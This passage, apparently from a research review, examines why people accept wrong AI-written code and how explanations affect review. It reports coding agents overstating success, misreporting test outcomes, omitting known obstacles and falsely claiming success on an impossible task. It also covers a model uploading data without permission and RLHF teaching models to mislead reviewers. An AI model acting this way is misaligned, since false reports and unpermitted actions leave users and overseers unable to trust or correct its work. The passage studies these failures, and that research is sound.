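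"Unfaithful" covers claims that conflict with the log and claims that go beyond what it establishes. Claims that go beyond the log may still be true, so the 37% is not a rate of false reports, let alone of faulty code. The rate per claim is also lower. The researchers tested an automatic detector on 2,356 of the claims, and its published error rates imply that about a fifth were unfaithful. The figure covers a mixture of agents, so it does not give a rate for any one model.

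They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success made up 69% of these. In 21 cases the agent misreported the outcome of a check, and in 56 it treated a real but limited step as proof of more than it showed. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so the proportions may differ for unnoticed ones.

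An agent can truthfully report that tests passed even though its code is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts 184 failed attempts in which the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. In 93 of them, that run used the project's own test suite.

Deliberately simple tests find fewer false reports. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small projects in which a shortcut would look like finished work. In 12 runs each, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. That is a much narrower failure than making one unsupported claim in a long report, which probably explains much of the difference from the 37%.

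Most of the unfaithful claims in the SWE-chat reports could be detected from the agents' logs. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and its log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. Their detector, which uses the same model with more specific checks, found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues also wrote the labels, so the detector may do less well against labels written by someone else.

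### Developers' own measurements

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The agency Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's June card as giving a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The large drop suggests real improvement, but it comes from one developer's test and doesn't show how often Fable 5 misreports its work in ordinary use.

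Results for OpenAI's models have been less encouraging. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. Its output included a claim of success in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Any such claim was false because the task was impossible, so this rate too is a poor guide to everyday work.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of employees' real coding tasks. That category includes uploading data without permission as well as inventing research results, so the figure is not a rate of false success claims.

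None of these percentages describes the newest models. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). According to OpenAI's card for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

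## An experiment on judging generated assertions with and without explanations

An inaccurate explanation does harm only if it changes what a reviewer accepts. Kaufman and Murali, working with Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres, tested whether it does by showing programmers the same code with an accurate comment, one of three kinds of inaccurate comment, or no comment.

Participants in the experiment judged assertions. Some researchers want people to review assertions instead of whole programs, because an assertion is short and a computer can check it on every run. Shuvendu Lahiri argues for this in *Intent Formalization* (2026), citing a test in which model-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects. This approach works only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

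### Assertions and comments

Each participant saw a Python function, a short description of what it should do, and an assertion about its result, sometimes with a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume that the function was right and decide whether the assertion described it accurately, so the function and its description served as the specification.

The assertions came from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), an earlier paper with Endres as first author. In that work, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote assertions for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming exercises. The new experiment used 26 functions for which the models had produced at least one correct and one incorrect assertion. The researchers left out assertions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax.

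An assertion is correct if it never raises an error on a result that the function's description allows. Such an assertion can still let wrong results through, so the researchers also asked participants how completely each assertion captured the function's behavior.

Every assertion came in five versions. The table uses `common`, the function described earlier that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates.

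| Comment | How it relates to the assertion | Example for the correct `common` assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Allows the same results | Gives every condition |
| Over-specified | Stricter than the assertion | Adds that each element occurs only once in each input list |
| Under-specified | Laxer than the assertion | Leaves out the ban on duplicates |
| Incorrect | Stricter on some results, laxer on others | Requires all the shared elements, but doesn't mention order or duplicates |
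| None | | |

"Incorrect" here means the comment misdescribes the assertion. The incorrect comment in the table fairly describes what the function should do, which is return all the shared elements. But the assertion doesn't enforce that, and would pass if the function returned an empty list even when the two lists had elements in common.

The experiment had 260 items, with two assertions per function and five versions of each assertion. Each participant was assigned ten items to judge. The researchers kept 86 of 106 survey submissions, dropping people who failed attention checks. Two thirds of the remaining participants were professional developers, and their average age was 27. The researchers also removed answers given in under 20 seconds, which left 719 judgements, or about 14 per assertion.

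### Half of the wrong assertions got through

Participants judged 73.9% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). They therefore accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions. The odds of a right answer were 2.94 times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones, although the share of right answers was only about 1.5 times as high.

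The gap between 74% and 49% mainly reflects participants' willingness to accept assertions. They accepted about 62% overall, although half were wrong by design. Their ability to tell right from wrong is measured by the difference between their acceptance rates for correct assertions (73.9%) and incorrect ones (51.0%), which was 23 percentage points.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether their judgments were right. On a scale from 0 to 5, it averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 regardless of whether the assertion was correct and whether the participant judged it correctly.

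Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123.0 seconds on average, against 97.1 seconds for those who accepted one. With correct assertions, the times differed little, at 103.4 seconds for right answers and 108.4 for wrong ones. This doesn't prove that reading more slowly catches more errors, because someone who already suspects an error may spend the extra time confirming it.

### The `common` function

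The largest gap was on `common`, where 92.3% of participants recognised the correct assertion and 10% caught the incorrect one. With shorter variable names, the incorrect assertion is:

```python
assert ret == sorted([x for x in l1
                      if x in l2 and ret.count(x) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result, and `l1` and `l2` are the two input lists. The assertion goes through `l1`, keeps the elements that also occur in `l2`, sorts them and compares the sorted list with `ret`. The last condition, `ret.count(x) == 1`, doesn't remove duplicates, although it looks as if it does. It counts how often an element occurs in `ret`, where a correct function has already removed the duplicates. If a shared element occurs twice in `l1`, the assertion keeps both copies.

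The function's description includes two examples, and the incorrect assertion passes on both. Running it on [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] exposes the fault.

| Input lists | Correct result | List the assertion builds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 4, 34, 653, 2, 5] and [5, 7, 1, 5, 653, 121] | [1, 5, 653] | [1, 5, 653] | Passes |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | Passes |
| [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] | [1] | [1, 1] | Raises an error |

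The duplicate in the first example, the number 5, is in the second list, where it does not make the assertion fail, so a reviewer who ran the assertion on the documented examples would have had more reason to accept it.

Kaufman and Murali publish separate figures for five functions, the three with the widest gaps between correct and incorrect assertions and the two with the narrowest. Restated as acceptance rates, they look like this:

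| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

On the first three functions, participants could hardly tell the two assertions apart. They accepted both nearly every time on `common` and rejected both nearly every time on `match_parens`. So the 92% who accepted the correct assertion on `common` are poor evidence that people understood it, since almost as many accepted the wrong one. Each percentage comes from few people (10% may be one person out of ten), but the table suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on the particular assertion.

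### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose reviewers with these overall acceptance rates check 100 assertions, 80 of which are right. They would accept about 59 of the right ones (80 × 0.739) and 10 of the wrong ones (20 × 0.510). About 15% of the accepted assertions would then be wrong, compared with 20% before the review. The reviewers would also reject about 21 right assertions and 10 wrong ones, so about two thirds of their rejections would be mistakes.

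The same calculation works for any starting point:

odds that an accepted item is wrong = odds that it was wrong before review × (0.510 ÷ 0.739).

The last fraction is 0.69, so an acceptance lowers the odds of an error by less than a third.

| Wrong before review | Wrong among accepted items |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 62% | 53% |

The 62% comes from *DeCon* (2025), which reports that more than 62% of the test assertions four models wrote for HumanEval functions were wrong. Each of those assertions checked the output for one chosen input, so people might judge them better or worse than postconditions. The table is illustrative and assumes that reviewers behave the same way whatever share of the items is wrong, but people who kept finding errors would probably become more suspicious.

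Adding a second reviewer would cut the share of wrong assertions in the first example from 15% to about 11% if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. The actual drop would likely be smaller. Nine in ten people accepted the same wrong assertion about `common`, so a second reviewer would probably have accepted it too.

### What the comments changed

Before running the experiment, Kaufman and Murali registered the hypothesis that comments would help people judge assertions, depending on the comments' quality. Comments made no significant difference overall, and even exact comments did not make people significantly more accurate than having no comment. The effect of comments also did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect assertions.

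The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the comments. Each comment condition had roughly 144 judgements, so the difference in accuracy between two conditions is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. A comment that raised accuracy by five points could easily have gone undetected.

Exact comments took time to read. Participants spent about 114.5 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment, 105 to 112 seconds on one with an inaccurate comment, and 94.3 seconds on one without a comment.

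Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with under-specified comments, the lowest accuracy the paper reports, against 62.7% with no comment. The statistically significant difference, however, was between under-specified and exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). If a reviewer judges two out of three assertions correctly with exact comments, her odds of being right are 2 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.58 would lower them to 1.16 to 1, or about 54% accuracy.

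Under-specified comments also made participants surer. Their confidence averaged 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment (p = 0.005).

Under-specified comments made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. Accuracy was also lower with under-specified comments (54.3%) than with no comment (62.7%), but the researchers call that difference anecdotal, and it is within the margin of error. The results therefore don't establish that under-specified comments made people both less accurate and more confident than having no comment.

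The accuracy result is also weaker than the confidence result. It involves comparing exact comments with each of the three inaccurate kinds, and a simple correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017. The researchers did not make this correction, on the grounds that they fitted a single statistical model for each outcome. The confidence result would remain significant after a correction for comparing no comment with all four kinds. It is therefore fairly likely that an incomplete comment raises confidence, but less certain that it leads to worse judgements.

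The comments in this experiment were mild compared with what coding assistants write. The published examples describe a condition ("Ensures that all elements in the return value are present in both lists") without arguing that the assertion is correct. A chat answer claiming that the bug is fixed may well have a stronger effect. The paper combines correct and incorrect assertions when it reports accuracy for the comment conditions, so it does not give a false acceptance rate for each kind of comment.

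### How ten developers reasoned

To find out why people missed errors, the researchers asked ten more developers, seven professionals and three students, to think aloud as they each judged assertions for the five functions in the table of acceptance rates. Three of the assertions were incorrect and two were correct, and all had exact comments.

In 31 of the 50 judgements, the developers first read the description or the comment, formed an expectation from it and then checked the code against that expectation. The researchers identified five strategies for reaching a verdict, and people often combined them:

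- Clause comparison: matching the conditions in the assertion with those of the function. One developer noticed that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion".
- Logic walk-through: following the data through the assertion step by step.
- Positive examples: working out by hand an input and result that the assertion accepts.
- Negative examples: working out by hand a case in which the assertion fails. One developer saw that the inputs 3 and 3 should give −1, which the assertion would reject.
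- Intuition: deciding that the assertion seems right or wrong without a systematic check.

Comparing clauses worked well when an assertion lacked a condition, as with the missing integer check. It probably works badly on `common`, because the incorrect assertion seems to cover every requirement, with clauses for membership of both lists, sorting, and something to do with duplicates.

A negative example such as [1, 1, 2] would expose the fault in `common`, but the developers mostly looked for one when they already doubted the assertion. They used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion.

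Intuition played a part in 12 judgements, seven of which were wrong. The developers made only 11 wrong judgements in all. They were right 78% of the time, more often than participants in the main experiment, even though the researchers had picked three of the five functions for their wide gaps. Thinking aloud may have made the developers more careful. They may also have relied on intuition when an assertion was hard, which would make intuition a sign of difficulty rather than the cause of the mistakes.

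Exploratory analyses of the main experiment partly fit this account. Participants did better on assertions that checked a value's type or a numerical equality, which are easy to compare with a description, and somewhat worse on assertions with an "if this, then that" structure. Incorrect assertions were slightly more complex on average, but that did not explain why participants missed them.

Participants tended to rate correct assertions as more complete when the assertions could detect more of the deliberately introduced bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18.

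The researchers found no effect on participants' accuracy from programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience, so the result provides little evidence about specialists with decades of practice.

### Short functions and older models

The researchers registered only their hypotheses about comments in advance, and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions during early analysis. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 51% false acceptance rate comes from 26 incorrect assertions, and a different 26 could give a noticeably different rate.

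GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 date from 2023. Kaufman and Murali expect their results to hold for newer models because they were studying human understanding. That is plausible for how people read, but better models make fewer errors and perhaps different ones. *Intent Formalization* reports that GPT-4 already wrote much sounder and more complete postconditions than GPT-3.5. But in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 still made errors when writing specifications for 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Tests showed that some of its postconditions were too weak or too strict, even though the checker had verified the code against them. If the remaining errors are subtler than those of 2023, reviewers could accept a larger share of them.

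Every function in the experiment was short and stood alone, and participants judged an assertion about it rather than a whole program. The researchers suspect that people would do worse on more complex code. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) suggests that overconfidence about whole programs depends on how clearly people have set out what they want. In that study, 72 people wrote small Python programs with ChatGPT and predicted how well the programs would do on hidden tests. Participants who wrote no specification first overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points. Those who first had to list edge cases, forbidden behavior and conditions that must always hold underestimated theirs by 22 points. Their programs failed 11 of the 33 tests on average, compared with 22 for the first group. Some of the overestimation may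 have occurred because the tests covered rules that the task description did not state.

### Developers given wrong repairs

In an earlier experiment, developers received complete repairs that they could apply to real bugs. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) studied tools that search for a change that makes a faulty program pass its failing tests. These tools often find a change that passes the tests without fixing the fault.

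Forty students, with a median of six years' programming experience, each worked on four bugs from real Java projects, with about 30 minutes for each bug. They received no suggested repair for one bug, and for each of the others they received a repair written by the project's developers or a correct or wrong one from a tool. All the suggested repairs passed the project's tests. The researchers did not say where a repair came from or whether it was right, but they warned participants that passing the tests would not prove that the bug was fixed.

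| Suggestion | Submitted a correct repair | Submitted a wrong repair that passed the tests | Submitted a repair that failed the tests | Submitted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong repair from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct repair from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developers' own repair | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows each add up to more than 40 because the tool's repair and the developers' repair were identical for one bug, and the researchers counted those sessions in both.

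When the suggested repair was wrong, 27 of 40 participants (67.5%) submitted a wrong repair that passed the tests, compared with 6 of 40 when they had no suggestion. Much of that increase came from people who might otherwise have submitted nothing, since the number submitting nothing fell from 15 to 3. The number of correct repairs fell from 15 to 8, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

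Debugging success rose from 38% without a suggestion to 98% with a correct repair from a tool. The paper's headline figure, a 14,000% increase in debugging success, is a change in odds.

Participants could partly tell good suggestions from bad ones. On average, they rated the wrong repairs 6.05 out of 10 for quality and the tools' correct repairs 8.75. One wrote that a wrong repair was "treating symptoms rather than disease". Yet most people given a wrong repair still submitted a wrong one. Because they had a time limit and faced no penalty for a bad repair, some may have submitted code they doubted, so the 67.5% is not strictly a false acceptance rate. In the assertion experiment, participants only had to judge the assertions, and they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

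Many participants also submitted repairs for bugs they did not understand. After a wrong suggestion, they failed to show that they understood the bug in 30 of 40 sessions, compared with 27 of 89 after a correct one. When they did not understand the bug, they used the suggestion as their repair about three quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. As in the assertion experiment, more experienced participants did not do measurably better.

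The repair experiment tested code suggestions without explanations, so people can adopt wrong code in large numbers even without a persuasive explanation. Its tools were older than today's chat assistants. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan a similar experiment in which freelance developers fix security holes with and without a language model. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 unaided repairs passed the functional tests but failed a security test. None of the 16 assisted repairs had this problem, but the numbers are too small to show a difference.

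## Why a plausible explanation makes wrong code easier to accept

People accept wrong code even without an explanation, but an explanation can make this more likely. It can shape what reviewers expect from the code, or make whoever wrote it seem competent. It can make them feel they understand code they have not worked through. And when checking is slow and agreeing takes one click, it can give them a reason to stop checking.

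Researchers have measured parts of each of these, but have rarely tested whether an explanation leads people to accept an error. Two of the most relevant experiments showed that explanations make people more willing to accept what an AI offers, but they used only correct code or correct advice, so they cannot show how people treat its mistakes.

### Reading the prose before the code

A reader who starts with the explanation already has an idea of what the code does when she looks at it. She may then look for lines that fit that idea, and `path.startswith("/safedir")` fits "It checks the prefix" very well. The developers who thought aloud for Kaufman and Murali usually read the explanation first, but it is an inference that this order causes people to miss errors. None of the studies discussed here tested this by having some people read the code first and others the explanation first.

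Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience to assess an AI's analyses of a television company's sales data from the explanations alone. The AI, Llama 3.1, wrote and ran the code, then described its methods and results in English. The researchers edited the descriptions where necessary to match the code. The remaining flaws were in the approach, so a reader could find them without seeing the code.

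Ten people each assessed eight analyses. Every task carried a note that the AI often made mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 base pay. Even so, participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and some serious flaws were not found by anyone. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although spotting this takes only basic marketing knowledge. They noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones.

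Virk and Liu suspected that readers accept the AI's choices because they don't think of alternatives. They tested this on 18 more people by setting out the method in separate steps. For half of each person's tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people had noticed this in the original format. Eight of nine noticed it with separate steps alone, but only four of nine did when alternatives were also listed. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though not the ones the alternatives pointed to.

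These groups are very small. The difference between five of ten and eight of nine has a p-value of about 0.14 by Fisher's exact test, so it could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that people miss flaws in an accurate explanation, even after a warning, than of why they miss them.

### Fluent prose as a sign of competence

A programmer who explains her code clearly probably understands it, so a clear explanation is some evidence that the code is good. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can write just as clearly about code that doesn't work. Developers may rely on it anyway because they have little else to judge the code by. Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in 2022 and found that AI code generation tools gave them few cues for judging whether to trust a suggestion (*Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered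 Code Generation Tools*, 2024).

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined the style of AI answers and how readers judged them. The researchers gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They used the free 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3.5, so this error rate doesn't apply to current models.

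The researchers also compared the wording of ChatGPT's and people's answers to 2,000 other questions. ChatGPT used causal words, such as "because", 24% more often than people did and tentative words, such as "perhaps", 10% less often. Their use of words expressing certainty, such as "always", did not differ significantly. ChatGPT's answers probably sounded confident because they gave more reasons and expressed fewer doubts. People also warned more often about a solution's side effects.

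Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones without being told which was which. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, and they could search the web and run the code. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

The 77% is weak evidence that people were drawn to wrong answers in particular. The researchers had chosen eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, so about 63% of the ChatGPT answers people picked would have been wrong even if they had picked among them at random. The study had 12 participants, too few for the gap between 63% and 77% to mean much.

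In interviews afterwards, seven of the twelve participants attributed their mistakes to ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. Participants may also be wrong about how much the style influenced them. To measure that influence, the researchers would have had to show some people a wrong answer in polished prose and others the same answer in plain prose.

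### Trusting the AI and following it

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the amount of explanation reviewers saw. In it, 34 people, about half of them professional developers, accepted or rejected nine real changes to a collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw only the recommendation for three changes, and a list of reasons as well for another three. For the last three, they also saw explanations attached to particular lines of code.

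| What the AI provided | Stated trust in the AI (out of 5) | Decisions that followed the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and line-by-line explanations | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

People said they trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanation, but they followed it most when it gave only a list of reasons. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rise in trust was significant only between the first and last rows, and the rise in agreement only between the first and second. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% was not significant, so it is unclear whether the extra detail made people less willing to follow the AI. A bug in the program that assigned the changes also made some pairings of change and explanation more common than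 others, so differences between the changes may have affected the results.

The AI's recommendation matched the project's real decision on all nine changes. By that standard, people who followed it were right, and adding reasons to the recommendation made people more accurate. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show what would happen if the recommendations were wrong.

This omission matters because giving reasons could improve overall accuracy while making people worse at catching errors. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of changes, and giving reasons raises agreement from 67% to 89% whether or not the AI is right. Overall accuracy would rise from about 64% to 81%, but people would also follow 89% of the wrong recommendations, up from 67%.

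Detailed explanations may also prompt doubt, though the evidence is slight. Participants had to justify each decision in writing, and every justification that questioned the AI's reasoning came from someone who had seen the line-by-line explanations. One person noticed that the argument seemed to contradict the recommendation and decided against the AI. The AI's recommendation matched the project's decision, so this counted as a mistake in the study. But questioning the reasoning in the same way could catch an error when the AI is wrong.

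### Comments and the feeling of understanding

Comments also make people use more of an AI's code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants each spent up to ten minutes solving a short JavaScript problem alone. They then received a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, and had up to ten more minutes to improve their own answer. They could copy the AI's code, use parts of it or ignore it.

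The researchers collected 251 responses and kept 173, excluding people who might have looked for help elsewhere and those who had made little effort. They measured adoption by how closely each person's final code resembled the AI's, combining four similarity measures that ignored comments.

People who received comments adopted significantly more of the code (β = 0.336, p = 0.027). If the researchers standardised the combined score in the usual way, this is about a third of a standard deviation. Comments and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in adoption (calculated from the published statistics), so most of it had other causes. ChatGPT wrote the two versions of each solution in response to separate requests, so they may have differed in more than their comments.

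Expertise did not measurably change the effect of comments. The researchers had expected comments to matter less to experienced programmers, but the estimated interaction was close to zero (−0.015, p = 0.92). Half of the participants had three years of programming experience or less, so the study provides little evidence about people who have reviewed code for decades.

Li and colleagues confirmed that all of the AI's solutions were correct by checking that each one passed every test on LeetCode, the website the problems came from. Adopting more of the code was therefore reasonable. Because no one received wrong code, the experiment provides no false acceptance rate and isn't evidence that comments make programmers accept bad code. If comments work the same way on wrong code, they would raise its adoption too.

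Li and colleagues suggest that comments help novices understand the code, while experts may take comments as a sign of quality, but they measured neither effect. They cite research by Börstler and Paech, who found that even poor comments make code seem easier to understand. A reader could therefore feel that she understands code because it has comments, even if they don't help her. Kaufman and Murali measured higher confidence with under-specified comments, which fits this account, though confidence in a verdict is not quite the same as a feeling of understanding.

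### Checking costs more than agreeing

Accepting a change takes a moment, while checking it can take an hour. A reviewer who weighs up her time would make a check when

p × d × L > c.

Here p is how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the code is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from letting the error through, and c is the effort the check takes. Few people calculate these numbers, so this is a simplification, but it separates two things an explanation can do.

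Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the code is wrong. Her check would find half of all errors, and a missed error would create ten hours of extra work. She would therefore expect the check to save half an hour on average. If a persuasive explanation lowers her estimate to 2%, the expected saving falls to six minutes, and she will skip the check if it takes fifteen. Skipping it is sensible if the code really is that reliable, but harmful if explanations of wrong code lower her estimate just as much.

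*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as written by an AI or a human had no statistically supported effect. Complex code takes more effort to check, but it is also harder to judge correctly with any amount of effort, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that extra effort.

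A heavy workload makes a careful review harder to fit in, because time spent on one change leaves less for the others in the queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

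The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

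Reviewers who find agreeing easier than checking would be expected to approve without comment, but a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to add. The study didn't measure how much wrong code reviewers accepted. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are reasons to doubt that quality suddenly collapsed, but neither measure would detect a security hole that nobody has noticed yet.

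Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 44% would withhold approval from an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which also reports a survey of 239 people, found that 78% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Reviewers who want to check more carefully may not have the time, and neither survey measured what they actually did.

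Data from public projects conflict on whether people review AI-written code less. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests produced by a person working with an AI closed without an explicit review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues studied public GitHub activity in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) and found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the rate for human-written pull requests. They warn that such comparisons can reverse depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. Even the more favourable trend measures only whether someone reviewed the code, not how carefully.

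### When an explanation makes checking easier

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, they should accept fewer errors when an explanation makes checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Overreliance means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, which is close to false acceptance.

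In five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Following a route already drawn through a difficult maze is much easier than finding one. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much people could earn. All three affected overreliance, and explanations reduced it when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. The researchers argue that earlier studies may have found no benefit from explanations because those explanations did not save people enough effort.

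This is direct evidence against the view that explanations always make people less careful. It also involved wrong answers, unlike the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues. Code is a harder case than a maze, however, because anyone can see a break in a drawn route, but a reader may not notice that a sentence about code has left something out. Financial incentives also have limits. The business users were competing for a bonus, but they could not find flaws they didn't know how to look for.

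An explanation helps a reviewer catch an error in code only if it is easier to check than the code itself and the check is likely to fail when the code is wrong. The explanation "It checks the prefix, so outside files cannot be opened" meets neither requirement, because testing its conclusion takes as much knowledge of file paths as reading the code does. A comment that leaves out a condition may be easy to check, but the check will not reveal the omission.

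By contrast, "Orders over £50 ship free" has both properties for a reviewer who knows that an order of exactly £50 should also qualify. An explanation that names an input and its expected result can also have both, since she can judge whether the result is right and run the code to see whether it occurs. In the invented example, an explanation that cut the check from fifteen minutes to five would make checking worthwhile even at an estimated error rate of 2%.

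### When the reviewer is an AI model

Companies have also responded to the growing volume of code with AI review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI review does not necessarily relieve human reviewers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it found it no easier to keep up than those who did not, and some worried about relying on it too much.

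A model reviewing code isn't under time pressure, but prose can still influence its judgment because the model usually receives the code, comments and description together as one text. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues changed features such as comments and variable names without changing what the code did. Every model they tested as a judge scored some code higher or lower as a result. Asking the models to write test cases before scoring did not remove the bias.

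Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. Models can check prose well when given the right evidence and instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did with agents' reports and logs. But such a model could still give too much weight to a reassuring comment when judging code.

A company can test its AI reviewer by giving it the same code changes with and without the comments and description, several times each because its answers vary. If the reviewer approves more of the wrong changes when the comments and description are present, they are misleading it. Removing them altogether may also remove the only record of what the change was supposed to do. The reviewer's own output is also an explanation, and a person who reads "No problems found" has to decide whether to check further.

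## What happens when a model is trained on what reviewers approve

Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the code that models write later, because developers train models on people's judgements of their output. If reviewers approve some kinds of wrong code more readily than others, this training can make those kinds more common.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its simplest form, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out, it has four steps:

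1. People rank or rate different outputs of a model.
2. If several people judged the same output, developers combine their ratings.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings.
4. They adjust the first model, over many rounds, so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that can diverge. True correctness is whether careful experts with no time limit would judge an output right. Human approval is whether one person with limited time judges it right. The training reward is an automatic score that stands in for approval, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. Step 4 raises the training reward directly, but raises approval and correctness only to the extent that they correlate with it.

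Approval can rise while correctness stays the same, because

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f,

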